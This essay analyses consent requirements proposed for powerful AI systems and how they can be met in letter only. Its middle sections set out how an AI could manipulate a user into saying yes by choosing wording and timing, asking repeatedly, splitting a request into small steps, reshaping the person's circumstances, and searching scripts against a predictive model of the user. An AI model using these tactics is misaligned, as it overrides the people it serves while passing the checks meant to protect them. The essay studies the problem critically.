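# Consent requirements for AI intervention in human lives, and how they can be met in letter only

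## What consent does and why it is proposed as a limit on AI

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A surgeon who cuts into a patient commits assault unless the patient has agreed to the operation. Many institutions have turned this moral principle into a *consent requirement*, a rule that forbids an action affecting a person unless someone has first obtained that person's consent in a specified form, such as a signature at a hospital or a click on a website. The signature or click is a *token of consent*, the observable sign that the rule counts as consent, and the party seeking consent is the *asker*.

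According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine of informed consent became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, displacing an older ethos in which patients trusted that the doctor knew best. In research, the push for consent came from abuse. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, made the subject's voluntary consent essential.

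Some writers on artificial intelligence want to extend consent requirements to AI systems, including future systems far more capable than the people they deal with. Such requirements are attractive because a person who can refuse keeps some control over even a much stronger party. But a sufficiently capable system may be able to obtain any consent it needs. A consent requirement is *met in letter only* when the party seeking consent passes the stated test but defeats the test's purpose.

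### A power to change what others may do

Philosophers class consent with promising and commanding as a *normative power*, an ability to change people's rights and duties by deciding to change them. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, found this effect close to magical because a person can remove a long-standing barrier to someone else's action with a nod. Unlike a promise, which puts an obligation on the person who makes it, consent creates a right for someone else. In Hurd's best-known examples, it can turn a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a football tackle without any change in the physical event.

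Consent removes the objection that belonged to the person consenting, but leaves every other objection in place. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a traveller who asks to borrow a friend's car to get to the airport. Once the friend agrees, taking the car no longer violates the friend's right to it. It might still be wrong, say because the trip is unimportant and the friend's family needs the car that week.

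It is hard to explain why people should have the power to consent in terms of anything more basic, but most answers appeal to autonomy, a person's control over the course of their own life. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) argues that a creature whose consent made little difference to what others may do with its body would not be the author of that part of its life. In Renzo's examples, someone without the power to consent could not have surgery, or have a neighbour come in to water the plants, without being wronged.

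Consent also protects the party that receives it. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, imagines a world without consent, in which an operation is permissible only if the patient stably and autonomously wants it. In that world, Arnold asks Beth for a procedure that is not strictly necessary. He sounds sincere, but people often misjudge their own desires, and if he has misjudged his, Beth will have done him a serious wrong and may owe him compensation. A conscientious Beth might well decline. Valid consent solves her problem because Arnold takes on the risk of his own error. Since consent moves moral risk from the asker to the person who gives it, an asker can have a reason to want it even if the action would not benefit that person.

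### Which yes counts

*Valid consent* is consent that makes an action permissible. It usually requires that the person was competent to decide, had adequate information and was free to refuse. A robber acquires no right to a wallet handed over under threat, however readily, because the owner was not free to refuse. Most practical rules also require a token of consent, such as a signature, so that other people can tell it was given.

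*Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd, 2005) discusses two legal cases in which a woman gave an outward sign of consent without validly consenting. In Massachusetts in 1891, a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants and held out her arm, unaware that the doctor was about to vaccinate her against smallpox. She appeared to the doctor to agree, but she had not consented to the vaccination. Hurd concludes that the doctor violated her rights but is excused because his mistake was reasonable. In Texas in 1992, a man broke into a woman's apartment with a knife, and she agreed to submit if he wore a condom. A grand jury declined to indict him for rape, and a participant later said that several members had taken the bargain for consent. The woman understood her options and chose between them, but she did not choose freely.

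The vaccination case bears on a long dispute about what consent is. On the mental-state view, consent is an attitude. Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that this attitude is the waiving of one's objection to the act, and that a nod or signature is only evidence of the waiver. Alexander, Hurd and Westen also defend the mental-state view in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, though each describes the attitude a little differently. Their opponents model consent on promising and hold that neither exists unless it is communicated. Hybrid accounts require both the attitude and the communication.

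Bolinger explains why the dispute is hard to settle. Consent has to involve the person's own agency, which suggests that it is an inner attitude. But other people also have to be able to observe it to know what they may do, which suggests that it is outward behaviour. She argues that communicating consent is ordinarily enough, even without the inner intention, provided there are strict limits on which behaviour may count as communicating it. Renzo focuses instead on the recipient. He considers a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car, and silently decides to let him have it. Renzo thinks the son does not then steal. But he also thinks consent is defective when the recipient is not responding to it, and that the son still owes something, such as an apology.

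These positions have odd consequences when the asker is very capable. If consent is an attitude, a system that reads people well could determine that it had permission before asking. If communication is enough, a system good at eliciting the right words could acquire permission from someone whose attitude never changed, and only Bolinger's limits would prevent this. Under either view, a rule can test only what someone can observe.

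Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, tried to list the conditions for consent in one place for designers of software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. One of his examples is an app that shares a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends in it. Alice's permission does not cover her friends, and Singh thinks that, ideally, every party an action might harm should consent to it. He sorts nine criteria for consent into three groups adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication.

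| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | Others can observe the consent |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the person |
| Subjective | Truth | The person's beliefs are true and complete |
| Subjective | Capacity | The person is mentally fit |
| Subjective | Cognition | The person believes they are consenting, and intends to |
| Subjective | Attention | The person is using their mental faculties |
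| Practical | Statutes | The person meets legal criteria such as a minimum age |
| Practical | Power | The asker does not subjugate the person |
| Practical | Honesty | The asker does not mislead the person |

An outsider can check visibility and the statutory criteria from a record. The other seven criteria concern the person's mind or the relation between the parties, and a record is at best indirect evidence of those. Hardly anyone has complete beliefs about anything they agree to, so the criteria are better read as ideals than as thresholds. The power criterion is hard to apply to a superior AI system, because greater ability is not in itself subjugation and Singh gives no test for when it becomes so.

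### Authorization and paperwork

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986), a chapter on medicine and research, already discussed the difference between a good record and a good decision. It claims that people use "informed consent" in two very different senses and rarely notice.

One sense of consent is *autonomous authorization*. The person substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free of control by others, acts intentionally, and authorizes a professional to go ahead. To authorize is to use one's own right to give someone else the right to act, and to take on some of the responsibility for what they then do. A child may submit to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp think patients often submit to doctors in this way.

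In the other sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies the institution's rules. Those rules mostly govern the person asking and the setting, such as what to disclose, whether a witness must be present, and how long to wait before going ahead. Their practical advantage is that an institution can monitor procedures far more easily than understanding. Health professionals call the result "consenting the patient", which means getting the form signed.

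Either sort of consent can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her badly injured twin after careful discussion and years of expecting that she might one day do so. In her state nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery, so her fully autonomous authorization has no legal effect. They illustrate the opposite failure with a real North Carolina statute. Under it, a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient did not. Consent was valid even if the doctor had disclosed nothing, so long as a reasonable person would have agreed once informed.

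They call this second failure a *false positive*, an authorization that meets the formal requirements without being substantially autonomous. Other things equal, they consider one set of rules better than another if it yields more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them and lets through fewer false positives. They don't set a percentage that a decent rule must reach. They accept that cost and patients' welfare can justify looser rules, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants them.

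Consent requirements for AI have this gap too, because they are rules meant to secure autonomous authorization. In a hospital, false positives, where the rules are met without that authorization, presumably come mostly from haste and habit, and nobody goes looking for them. An AI that could predict who would sign what, under which wording, could find them on purpose. It might also gradually start producing them simply because its designers had rewarded it for signatures.

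### Actual, hypothetical and idealized consent

Rules also differ in whose consent they require. *Actual consent* is consent the person really gives. *Hypothetical consent* is consent the person would give if asked under stated conditions. *Idealized consent* is consent the person would give if they were better informed, more rational or more reflective. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) includes cases that fit the last two. In one, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if awake. In the other, a walker heading for a bridge refuses to let anyone hold him back, but would agree if he knew the bridge was unstable. The North Carolina statute went further than both, because it replaced the patient with a reasonable person who might not resemble her at all.

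Enoch also distinguishes two values that are usually both called autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the last word on a matter that concerns you. *Nonalienation* is having the matter settled in line with your own deep commitments, whoever settles it. The two can conflict when a person's will is weak. Suppose a man deeply committed to staying sober orders a whisky, and a friend quietly pours it away. The friend has brought the man's evening closer to his commitments, but has also made the decision for him. Enoch holds that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. An AI system that understood people's commitments very well might therefore serve their nonalienation without giving them the last word on anything.

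### Living beside more capable minds

The AI proposal concerns a future in which people share the world with digital minds far more capable than they are. Such a mind might cure someone's illness, take over their finances or alter their character. Under the proposal, it may help or change a person only with that person's consent. Nobody then has to settle in advance what a good life is, because each person decides which help to accept. This requirement also restrains well-meaning systems, which a rule against harm would not.

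Ramana Kumar argues in *Consent across power differentials* that a powerful party can manipulate any indicator of whether it respects a weaker party's wishes, perhaps without meaning to. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in each situation the babysitter might set up. The babysitter can ask what the child wants, but because they already know which answer each way of asking will produce, they more or less choose the answer when they choose how to ask.

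Kumar asks what a party with enormous power should do if it sincerely cares about consent. He counts intelligence, speed and private knowledge as power, along with brute force. He doubts that asking once could ever be enough, because people need a chance to notice what they missed and to change their minds. He has no full solution, but suggests that the only real one may be to reduce the inequality of power.

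A commenter replied that Kumar was asking for the wrong thing, because consent presupposes that each person is the best available judge of their own good. The commenter argued that this is almost always true among adult humans, but it is false of a baby crawling toward danger, whom a sensible babysitter distracts, and might be false of an adult beside a benevolent superintelligence. On this view, the superintelligence should offer a choice when the person can understand the options and wants to decide, and should otherwise steer them away from dangers too complex for them to judge.

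Faden and Beauchamp's account of competence gives this some support. They define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, so a patient may be competent to decide about a simple procedure but not a complicated one. If an AI system's proposals became complicated enough, ordinary adults in general might not be competent to decide about them. In medicine, when a patient is not competent to make a decision, it passes to some other mechanism.

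Still, the commenter assumes that the superior mind cares about the person's well-being, and people want a consent requirement in large part because they can't be sure of that. The commenter also justifies overriding people on the ground that they would agree if they were as intelligent as the system. This is idealized consent, and it lets the system decide what the idealized person would say.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises an objection that holds even if an AI is certain to be benevolent. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only when nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that capacity is never used. By that standard, a perfectly kind superintelligent governor dominates the people under it unless they can effectively contest what it does. Rost doubts that they could,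 because contesting a decision requires being able to tell when it is arbitrary. He argues that theories of legitimate authority assume governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. This is also a problem for consent, since people who cannot tell when an interference is arbitrary will have trouble telling when a request for their consent is fair.

Campaigners have also applied the idea of consent to whole populations. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Rost counts more than 133,000 signatories. The organisers plainly have consent in mind, although the statement does not use the word. Hardin (2026),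 in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, objects that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent" and quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." In the institute's own US poll, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

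Buy-in is a weaker protection than individual consent because a minority that refuses superintelligence gets it anyway once enough other people have agreed, whereas a patient who refuses an operation does not undergo it. The statement also doesn't specify what would count as buy-in. It could be a poll or a referendum, and by the time anyone held one, people might be forming their opinions of AI largely in conversation with AI systems.

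## How an AI could obtain a yes without respecting the person

Most consent requirements have the same logical form:

*The asker may do action a to person p if p answers yes to message m at time t and passes the attached tests.*

A typical rule specifies what counts as a yes and which tests *p* must pass, such as being an adult, being sober and being able to explain what she has agreed to. But it lets the asker choose the message *m* and the moment *t*, and puts few limits on what the asker does beforehand. Read literally, the rule allows the action as soon as one message at one moment gets a yes, even if *p* would have refused any other message or the same message at any other moment.

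Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, manages her own savings and uses an AI system every day. The system's training rewards it for taking over people's finances. A human adviser who wanted Ruth's business would probably ask in the usual way and accept her answer. A system that can predict Ruth's answers could instead estimate how likely she is to say yes and pass the tests under each combination of message, moment and events leading up to the question. The rule does not forbid the system from doing this and then using the combination most likely to succeed.

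Ruth's yes is much weaker evidence of what she wants when the asker has searched for the approach most likely to get it. Suppose she would want half the proposals she receives if she thought them over. An ordinary asker might get a yes to 90 percent of the wanted proposals and 10 percent of the unwanted ones, so 90 percent of her yeses would be for something she wants. An asker that searches for the most effective approach might get a yes to 99 percent of the wanted proposals and 90 percent of the unwanted ones. Only 52 percent of her yeses would then be for something she wants, which is close to the 50 percent she would get if every proposal were carried out without asking her.

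### What the asker can vary

The easiest thing for an AI to change is the wording of its request. "I would control your savings account" and "you would never have to open another letter from the tax office" can both accurately describe the same arrangement, but Ruth might refuse the first and accept the second.

An AI could also obtain a yes by choosing when to ask. Ruth might refuse a request on a quiet Sunday but agree to it on the evening after her bank sends her a letter she can't understand. She is competent both times, so a competence test would not distinguish the two answers. A system that talks to her every day would have a good idea of when she is tired or worried.

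The system can also choose whom to ask first. If the rule accepts a yes from either holder of a joint account, the system can go to the more willing one. Order can matter even when people answer only for themselves, because they can be swayed by what others have done. Suppose the first of five siblings will accept regardless of what the others do, the second will accept once one sibling has, the third once two have, and so on. If the system asks them in that order, all five accept. If it asks them in reverse, only the last one accepts. Each sibling's conditions for accepting are the same in both cases, and the system can truthfully tell each one how many have already agreed.

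The system could also obtain a yes by choosing which alternatives Ruth sees. The rule is about whether she accepts *a*, but she decides by comparing *a* with the other options she thinks she has. Perhaps she would most like a reminder whenever a bill is due. If the system never offers that, her yes shows only that she prefers handing over her finances to struggling alone. The system could also open with a much larger proposal, such as managing her house and medical care as well, so that handing over only her finances seems modest by comparison.

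Repeated asking works because the rule treats a yes as final but lets the asker try again after a no. If Ruth has a 5 percent chance of accepting each request, the chance that she accepts at least one of twenty is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). With forty-five requests, which take about six weeks at one a day, the chance rises to 90 percent.

These figures assume that her answers are independent, with the same 5 percent chance of a yes each time, which may not be true of real answers. The 5 percent could be an average over a population in which one person in twenty always accepts and everyone else always refuses, in which case asking twenty times gets a yes from no more people than asking once. If half the population never accepts and the other half accepts 10 percent of the time, twenty requests get a yes from about 44 percent of people. Repetition could also change the odds, lowering them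 if people get annoyed or raising them if they get worn down.

A system can also divide a large action into small steps. Ruth might refuse outright to give up control of her savings, but the system could ask for it in ten steps, beginning with reminders about bills and ending with full control. She judges each step against the one before, and none is a big change. If she has a 95 percent chance of accepting each step, she has about a 60 percent chance of accepting all ten (0.95^10).

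This result depends less on independence. If 95 percent is her chance of accepting each step given that she has accepted all the earlier ones, the 60 percent follows without any further assumption. If it is only her overall chance of accepting each step, the chance of ten yeses may not be 60 percent, but it can't fall below 50 percent, because the chance of at least one refusal is at most ten times 5 percent. If the system can also ask her once more about each step she refuses, and she again has a 95 percent chance of accepting, it gets through all ten about 97.5 percent of the time.

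The hardest method to detect is changing the person's circumstances before asking. The system might handle Ruth's bills as a favour for a few months, until she is out of practice. It might recommend a new bank whose website she then finds baffling. When it finally asks to take over, yes may be the sensible answer, and she may give it calmly and with a full understanding of her situation. Tests that examine only the question and the answer would miss this, because the system changed her circumstances months earlier.

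### A story about a badly written consent rule

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 fan fiction story by Iceman, combines several of these moves. According to its summary on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, a games company builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Her only drive is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". She works out that she can do this best by uploading people, permanently moving their minds into the game and destroying their bodies. Her programming requires their consent and forbids her to coerce them.

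The rule requires only that a person say or write that they consent, even if they are uninformed or not in a sound state of mind. Lars, an executive at the company, gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and the story hints that Celest-A.I. has put a large amount of alcohol into his blood to make him easier to persuade. With David, who is lonely, she plays on his lack of success in dating. As more people upload, including some who did essential jobs, the world outside the game becomes a worse place to stay. When Lars objects that manipulating events until people agree amounts to coercion, she answers that it isn't coercion under the definition her programmers gave her.

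After uploading, Lars has a miserable first month as a pony. He then learns that the AI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, though he would have refused at first. He asks why she didn't lead him to want the change, and when she stares at him, he realises that she has.

A story is not evidence that any of this would work, since its author decides how the characters respond. Iceman also gave the AI an unusually weak rule. Most legal systems would reject Lars's drunken yes, and requiring him to be sober would have ruled it out. The yes that followed his bad month would be harder to rule out with a better definition of consent, because by then he really did want the change, and Celest-A.I. altered his mind only after he had asked her to.

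### Searching before asking

Repeated asking and small steps leave a record. An auditor who saw nineteen refusals before a yes would be suspicious, and a rule could limit the number of requests. But a system that can predict a person's answers can skip the requests that the person would refuse.

Suppose the system can write 1,000 truthful scripts for asking Ruth, and each has a 1 percent chance of both passing every test and getting her to say yes. On average, ten of the scripts would work. If the chances are independent, there is only about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) that none would. An asker who can't tell which scripts work has a 1 percent chance of success with a single request. A perfect predictor can try all 1,000 on its model of Ruth, find one that works and then speak to her once. The record would contain only that polite, truthful request and her yes, with every test passed.

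A thousand scripts is a small number for such a system. If it has twenty true and relevant facts about a proposal and mentions five of them, it can choose the five in 15,504 ways, or about 1.9 million if order counts. Most of these versions will resemble one another, which weakens the assumption of independence. If the 1,000 scripts are variations on 100 different approaches, and all the variations of an approach succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works falls to 63 percent. With only ten approaches, it falls to under 10 percent. The chance of success therefore depends on how many really different ways there are of putting the proposal to Ruth, and nobody knows how many there are for a real person.

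Adding tests seems the natural way to make the rule stricter. Suppose a new test blocks nine in ten of the scripts that used to succeed. The table shows the effect of adding one such test, then a second, again assuming independence.

| Chance that any one script works | Asker who picks one script blindly | Perfect predictor with 1,000 scripts | Perfect predictor with 10,000 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
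| 1% (original tests) | 1% | 99.996% | Practically 100% |
| 0.1% (one more test) | 0.1% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% (two more tests) | 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |

For an asker who cannot predict Ruth's answers, each new test cuts the chance of success by a factor of ten, and a rule-maker who had only dealt with such askers would conclude that the tests work very well. A system that can predict her answers can offset each test by writing ten times as many scripts, which might take a little more computing time. This works because most tests are further questions. In a comprehension check, Ruth has to explain the arrangement, and a waiting period in effect means asking her again next week. A review panel questions other people, whose answers the system may also be able to predict. The system can therefore search for a script that leads to a yes and to answers that pass all the tests.

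A test can stop an AI that predicts Ruth's responses if no available script could get her to pass it for something she doesn't want. Searching through a million scripts then won't help the AI. A good test against this kind of asker therefore has to separate wanted actions from unwanted ones, and difficulty alone isn't enough. Another possible remedy is to restrict how the asker behaves, for example by banning it from searching through scripts at all.

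### Where the argument weakens

Perfect prediction is a strong assumption, and fairly good prediction is much less effective. Suppose ten of the 1,000 scripts would work, and the system recognises 90 percent of the working scripts but also mistakes 10 percent of the useless ones for working ones. It will pick out nine scripts that work and 99 that don't. If it chooses one of these 108 at random, its chance of success is about 8 percent, which is eight times better than blind choice, but Ruth will still usually refuse. If the system mistakes only 1 percent of the useless scripts for working ones, its chance rises to almost 48 percent. When working scripts are rare, most of the danger comes from the last improvements in accuracy, so a system could look fairly harmless in persuasion tests and become much more effective after a modest upgrade.

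Some answers may also be unpredictable in principle, or close to it. If Ruth's reply depends on a phone call she gets that morning, a system that doesn't know about the call can only find the script with the best odds. A limit on repeated requests is then useful again, because the first attempt may fail and give the system a reason to ask again.

Some people refuse no matter what anyone says. If 20 percent of a population would turn down a proposal under every script, no search over scripts can get more than 80 percent to agree. Someone who never buys from callers, for example, doesn't need to judge whether a particular caller is honest, but also turns away callers who have something worth buying. Always refusing may not protect everything the person cares about, either. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, the last man on Earth never agrees to upload, and Celest-A.I. never uploads him. According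 to TV Tropes, she begins to consume the planet shortly after he dies.

The argument also assumes that the system asking for consent has a stake in getting a yes. Without that stake, it has no reason to look for the script most likely to get one. If it cared about what Ruth wanted, it could use the same predictions to find the question that would best reveal her wishes, perhaps by discarding any wording that would get a yes from her regardless of them. But a system can have a stake in a yes without having selfish aims. It may be convinced that Ruth would be better off with its help, or its developers may have measured its success by how many users accept its suggestions.

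### Persuasion without a lie

Long before current AI systems existed, participants in online forums on AI risk argued about whether a ban on dishonest methods would solve the problem. In one discussion, a participant suggested that designers might stop a superintelligent system from using its power to get around human objections by requiring it to obtain uncoerced consent. The participant added that it would be silly to require consent but leave the system free to coerce it.

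Another participant replied that coercion is a matter of degree. Even without lies, omissions, threats or creating addiction, the system could present its plan so that people would accept it fairly easily. It could truthfully describe an overwhelming pleasure that was a real consequence of the plan rather than a bribe or a drug. If part of the plan seemed horribly alien, the system could explain it with a clear analogy, or lead people to it through a long introduction in which each idea was only slightly stranger than the last.

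The first participant accepted that a system might avoid everything a human would honestly call coercion, blackmail or lying by omission, and still get agreement by means that would horrify people if they had ever thought of them. But the participant was not sure this horror was a good enough reason to reject those means. Someone else concluded from the thread that building a superintelligence to ask for consent was a bad idea.

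That conclusion goes too far, because good teachers use the same method. A physics teacher explaining that moving clocks run slow will use analogies and proceed in small steps, and nobody thinks this makes the students' agreement worthless. One difference is how much the method's success depends on the conclusion being right. It should be harder for a teacher to lead the same students to a false conclusion by honest steps, because at some point a step would fail. If a system could lead Ruth to agree just as easily whether or not the arrangement suited her, an observer could learn very little about the arrangement from her agreement, even if every sentence she heard was true.

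Even if the system had to disclose all twenty facts, it could still choose among scripts, though fewer of them. It could decide which fact to put first, which to illustrate with an example and which to place in the middle of a long paragraph. Philosophers disagree about where this sort of influence becomes manipulation, and a rule against lying does not settle the question.

### Asking permission to persuade

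The most direct reply is that a system should need consent to steer people toward a yes. Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, took this position in 2015 in an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The exchange grew out of a paper he had presented the year before.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks a family of scenarios in which an AI with a well-meant goal does something monstrous. In one, an AI that is supposed to make people happy puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The paper proposes "checking code", a part of the program that would compare the AI's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already objected to a similar idea because an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers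 might do best by rewiring their brains so that they were satisfied.

Loosemore found it odd that an AI required to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before asking permission. The version he posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, attributes this to a hidden assumption that efficiency comes before everything else. Designers could make efficiency a minor goal, and he expected the checking code to "always have the last word on any action plans".

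The essay is about programmers' intentions. Everyone else's consent came up in the comments, where a critic suggested that the AI would not need force to get people onto the dopamine drip, because a smart enough system could use "choice engineering" to make them want it. Loosemore objected that there was no evidence an AI could do this. He also thought the critic had rigged the scenario. He argued that if people were asked beforehand whether to let an AI engineer their choices so that they would consent to things they now reject, they would say no, and the checking code would then stop it.

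His critics had two main answers. One was that people might not understand what they were being asked, because beyond a certain level of complexity the AI's plans would be impossible to explain to a human. The other was that consent can escalate. People agree to tasty food, then to slightly tastier food. A system could keep offering something more pleasant, getting consent at each step, until it was stimulating their brains directly. A third commenter defended the idea that an AI could manipulate people this effectively. With enough computing power, it could run large numbers of simulations to predict how people would respond, and manipulation mostly requires good prediction.

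Loosemore scorned the first critic's phrase "all-powerful". He asked why, if critics could give the AI any power that helped their argument, its programmers couldn't tell it to travel back in time and correct its own design. He was right to ask for evidence in 2015, and researchers have since measured how well AI systems persuade people. But the critics' case did not depend on an all-powerful AI, because getting consent one step at a time requires only that people accept small improvements, which they already do.

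Their underlying disagreement was over whether influencing somebody's future answers counts as an action that needs consent. Under the bare rule it doesn't, because the rule restricts *a* and treats the message *m* as just the means of asking. Loosemore in effect extended the rule to cover *m* and everything else the system does to affect the answer. This would block many of the moves described above, most obviously the changes to Ruth's circumstances. If the system had to ask, "May I make your banking harder so that you'll want my help?", she would refuse.

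The extended rule is hard to apply to ordinary conversation. Almost anything the system says to Ruth might affect what she later agrees to, so it would need permission to say almost anything. The request for permission might itself influence her. Somebody has to decide which influences are innocent enough to need no consent. If the system decides, it is judging its own conduct. If its designers decide, they have to write down a definition of choice engineering.

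The food example shows why such a definition is hard to apply. People would refuse if the AI asked to lead them by a hundred pleasant steps to a state they now find repugnant. Loosemore could fairly insist that the AI ask about the whole sequence of steps before the first one. That would work against a system with a plan, but not against one that offers people whatever they are most likely to accept next. Such a system might lead them to the same state without having a planned outcome to disclose.

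A separate criticism in the same discussion was that trickery might not be the main danger. The commenter thought informed consent worked well between individuals but less well for large systems, such as a program that matches donated organs to patients. Everybody involved may have agreed to take part, but that doesn't settle how the program should weigh extra years of life against fairness. In the rule's terms, the patients have said yes to an action whose description leaves out most of what matters. An AI that wanted few limits on its actions could ask for consent in equally general terms, and many people would probably give it.

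In his replies, Loosemore also said that his essay was only about an AI that forces people to do something while they scream in protest and still insists that they asked for it. He thought no system could do that and be both intelligent and sane. A system that gets consent by searching for the right script avoids this contradiction, because nobody is protesting and the people affected really have said yes. His defence also relies on the AI having code that checks its behaviour, takes priority over its other goals and applies the idea of consent as its designers intended. A system built that way would not try to get around the rule. But people who want a consent requirement because they can't tell whether a system is built that way would still need a rule that works when it isn't.

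## Actual consent: which kinds of influence make a yes invalid

A rule that requires actual consent leaves the decision to the person concerned. The system that would run Ruth's finances can't replace her answer with its own judgment of what is good for her, but it can still influence that answer. Friends, doctors and advertisers also influence people's answers, usually without making them invalid, so the rule needs a way to tell which kinds of influence make consent invalid.

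### Coercion and deception

Almost everyone agrees that coercion makes consent invalid. *SHAPE*, a catalogue of reasons why influence can be unethical (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), links coercion to leaving someone no choice, or no acceptable one. Someone asking for consent can remove the alternatives or, as a robber does with a threat, make them unacceptable. Offers usually leave consent valid. A salary changes what people are willing to do, but hardly anyone thinks this makes employment contracts invalid.

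Some proposals are hard to classify as threats or offers. Suppose the system has paid Ruth's bills for a year as a free service, and now tells her it will stop unless she hands over her savings as well. This is a threat if she was entitled to the free help, but it looks more like an offer if the help was a favour. Enoch doubts that anyone can define coercion without moral judgments of this kind, so a ban on coercion needs some view of what an AI system owes its users.

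Deception weakens consent because the person misunderstands what she is agreeing to or why she should want it. In one of Enoch's examples, a young woman who loves music lets someone take her instruments because she no longer wants a career in music. If she lost that ambition because somebody lied to her about her prospects, her permission may not have full force, even if the person taking the instruments had no part in the lie. A rule that required only the asker to be honest would not cover this case, and an AI system could benefit from lies told by other people or systems.

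True statements can also deceive. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) imagines a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" while knowing that everyone will. Deception in the usual sense requires an intention to make someone believe something false. Such an intention is hard to establish for an AI, since philosophers disagree about whether current systems have intentions.

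### Manipulation by true statements

Manipulation is the disputed case. Suppose the system tells Ruth five true things: she paid two bills late this year, the late fees came to £60, her sister uses the same service and likes it, the system has never missed a payment, and Ruth can cancel whenever she wants. It doesn't mention that a free reminder would have prevented both late payments. It chose these five facts out of twenty because its model of Ruth predicted they would get a yes. She thinks about the proposal overnight and agrees.

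On one account, influence is manipulative when it bypasses the person's reason. Ruth spent an evening reasoning, so on a narrow reading the system did not manipulate her. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues read the account more broadly, so that bypassing reason includes withholding information and customising how it is presented. On that reading the system's influence would be manipulative, but so would most lawyers' closing speeches. Tarsney worries that the account can also classify good advice as manipulative. If an adviser were so trustworthy that Ruth simply did what it recommended, it would have bypassed her deliberation, perhaps to her benefit.

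Trickery accounts focus instead on whether the influence causes the person to make a mistake. A 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues, which Tarsney discusses, includes getting someone to adopt "a faulty mental state". Everything Ruth learned from the system is true. If she now assumes that she has heard about all the main options, she is mistaken, and the system's approach depended on that mistake. But perhaps she doesn't assume this and just never thinks of reminders. Then her only error may be giving the £60 too much weight, and to establish that, somebody would have to decide how much weight it deserves.

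The system looks manipulative on accounts that treat manipulation as hidden influence. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish hiding the intention to influence someone from hiding the means. Ruth may realise that the system wants her to say yes, but she doesn't know that it tested its request on a model of her. The system could fix this by telling her. The disclosure would put some people off, but a system that can predict Ruth could look for a script that gets her to say yes even with the disclosure included. Tarsney thinks secrecy is inessential, because advertisements can do harm even though people know they are designed to manipulate.

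On pressure accounts, a yes is invalid when the asker attaches a burden to refusing. The system attaches none here, so its influence would not invalidate a yes by this test. The test works better for repeated asking, since every further request takes up Ruth's time and wears down her patience.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also list influence that is hard to resist. A script chosen because it is almost certain to work seems to fit that description, but so does a mathematical proof, which a competent reader can hardly help accepting. The difference is presumably that the proof, like the physics teacher's lesson, depends on its conclusion being right.

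The system clearly fails only under the hidden-influence accounts, and it might pass even those by saying one more sentence. All the accounts focus more on how the asker influences a particular decision than on where Ruth's preferences came from, which matters if the asker had months to shape them.

### Preferences shaped by injustice

In a 2020 article, Enoch examines when the history of a preference weakens consent based on it. He concentrates on *adaptive preferences*, which people form in response to a restricted set of options. The standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them.

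Enoch uses the term "adaptive preference" narrowly. A teenager wants to be a composer, finds that she lacks the talent, and chooses philosophy over law. If she always ranked philosophy above law, she is just taking the best option left. Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above composing as well, and would do so even if she could have become a great composer.

Enoch thinks such preferences are often irrational in one respect. The fox has learned that wanting the grapes is painful, which isn't evidence that they are sour. But Enoch doesn't think this makes the preference any less the fox's own. If the young philosopher gives away her instruments because of an adaptive preference of this harmless kind, the person who takes them isn't stealing them.

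The more troubling example is a woman raised in a community where women often go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do the same. On Harry Frankfurt's well-known account, a desire is someone's own if she wants to have it and to act on it. This woman may endorse her desire completely. Enoch thinks her endorsement shows how deep the oppression goes and makes her less autonomous. He doesn't think the content of the desire is the problem either, because another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society that didn't expect it.

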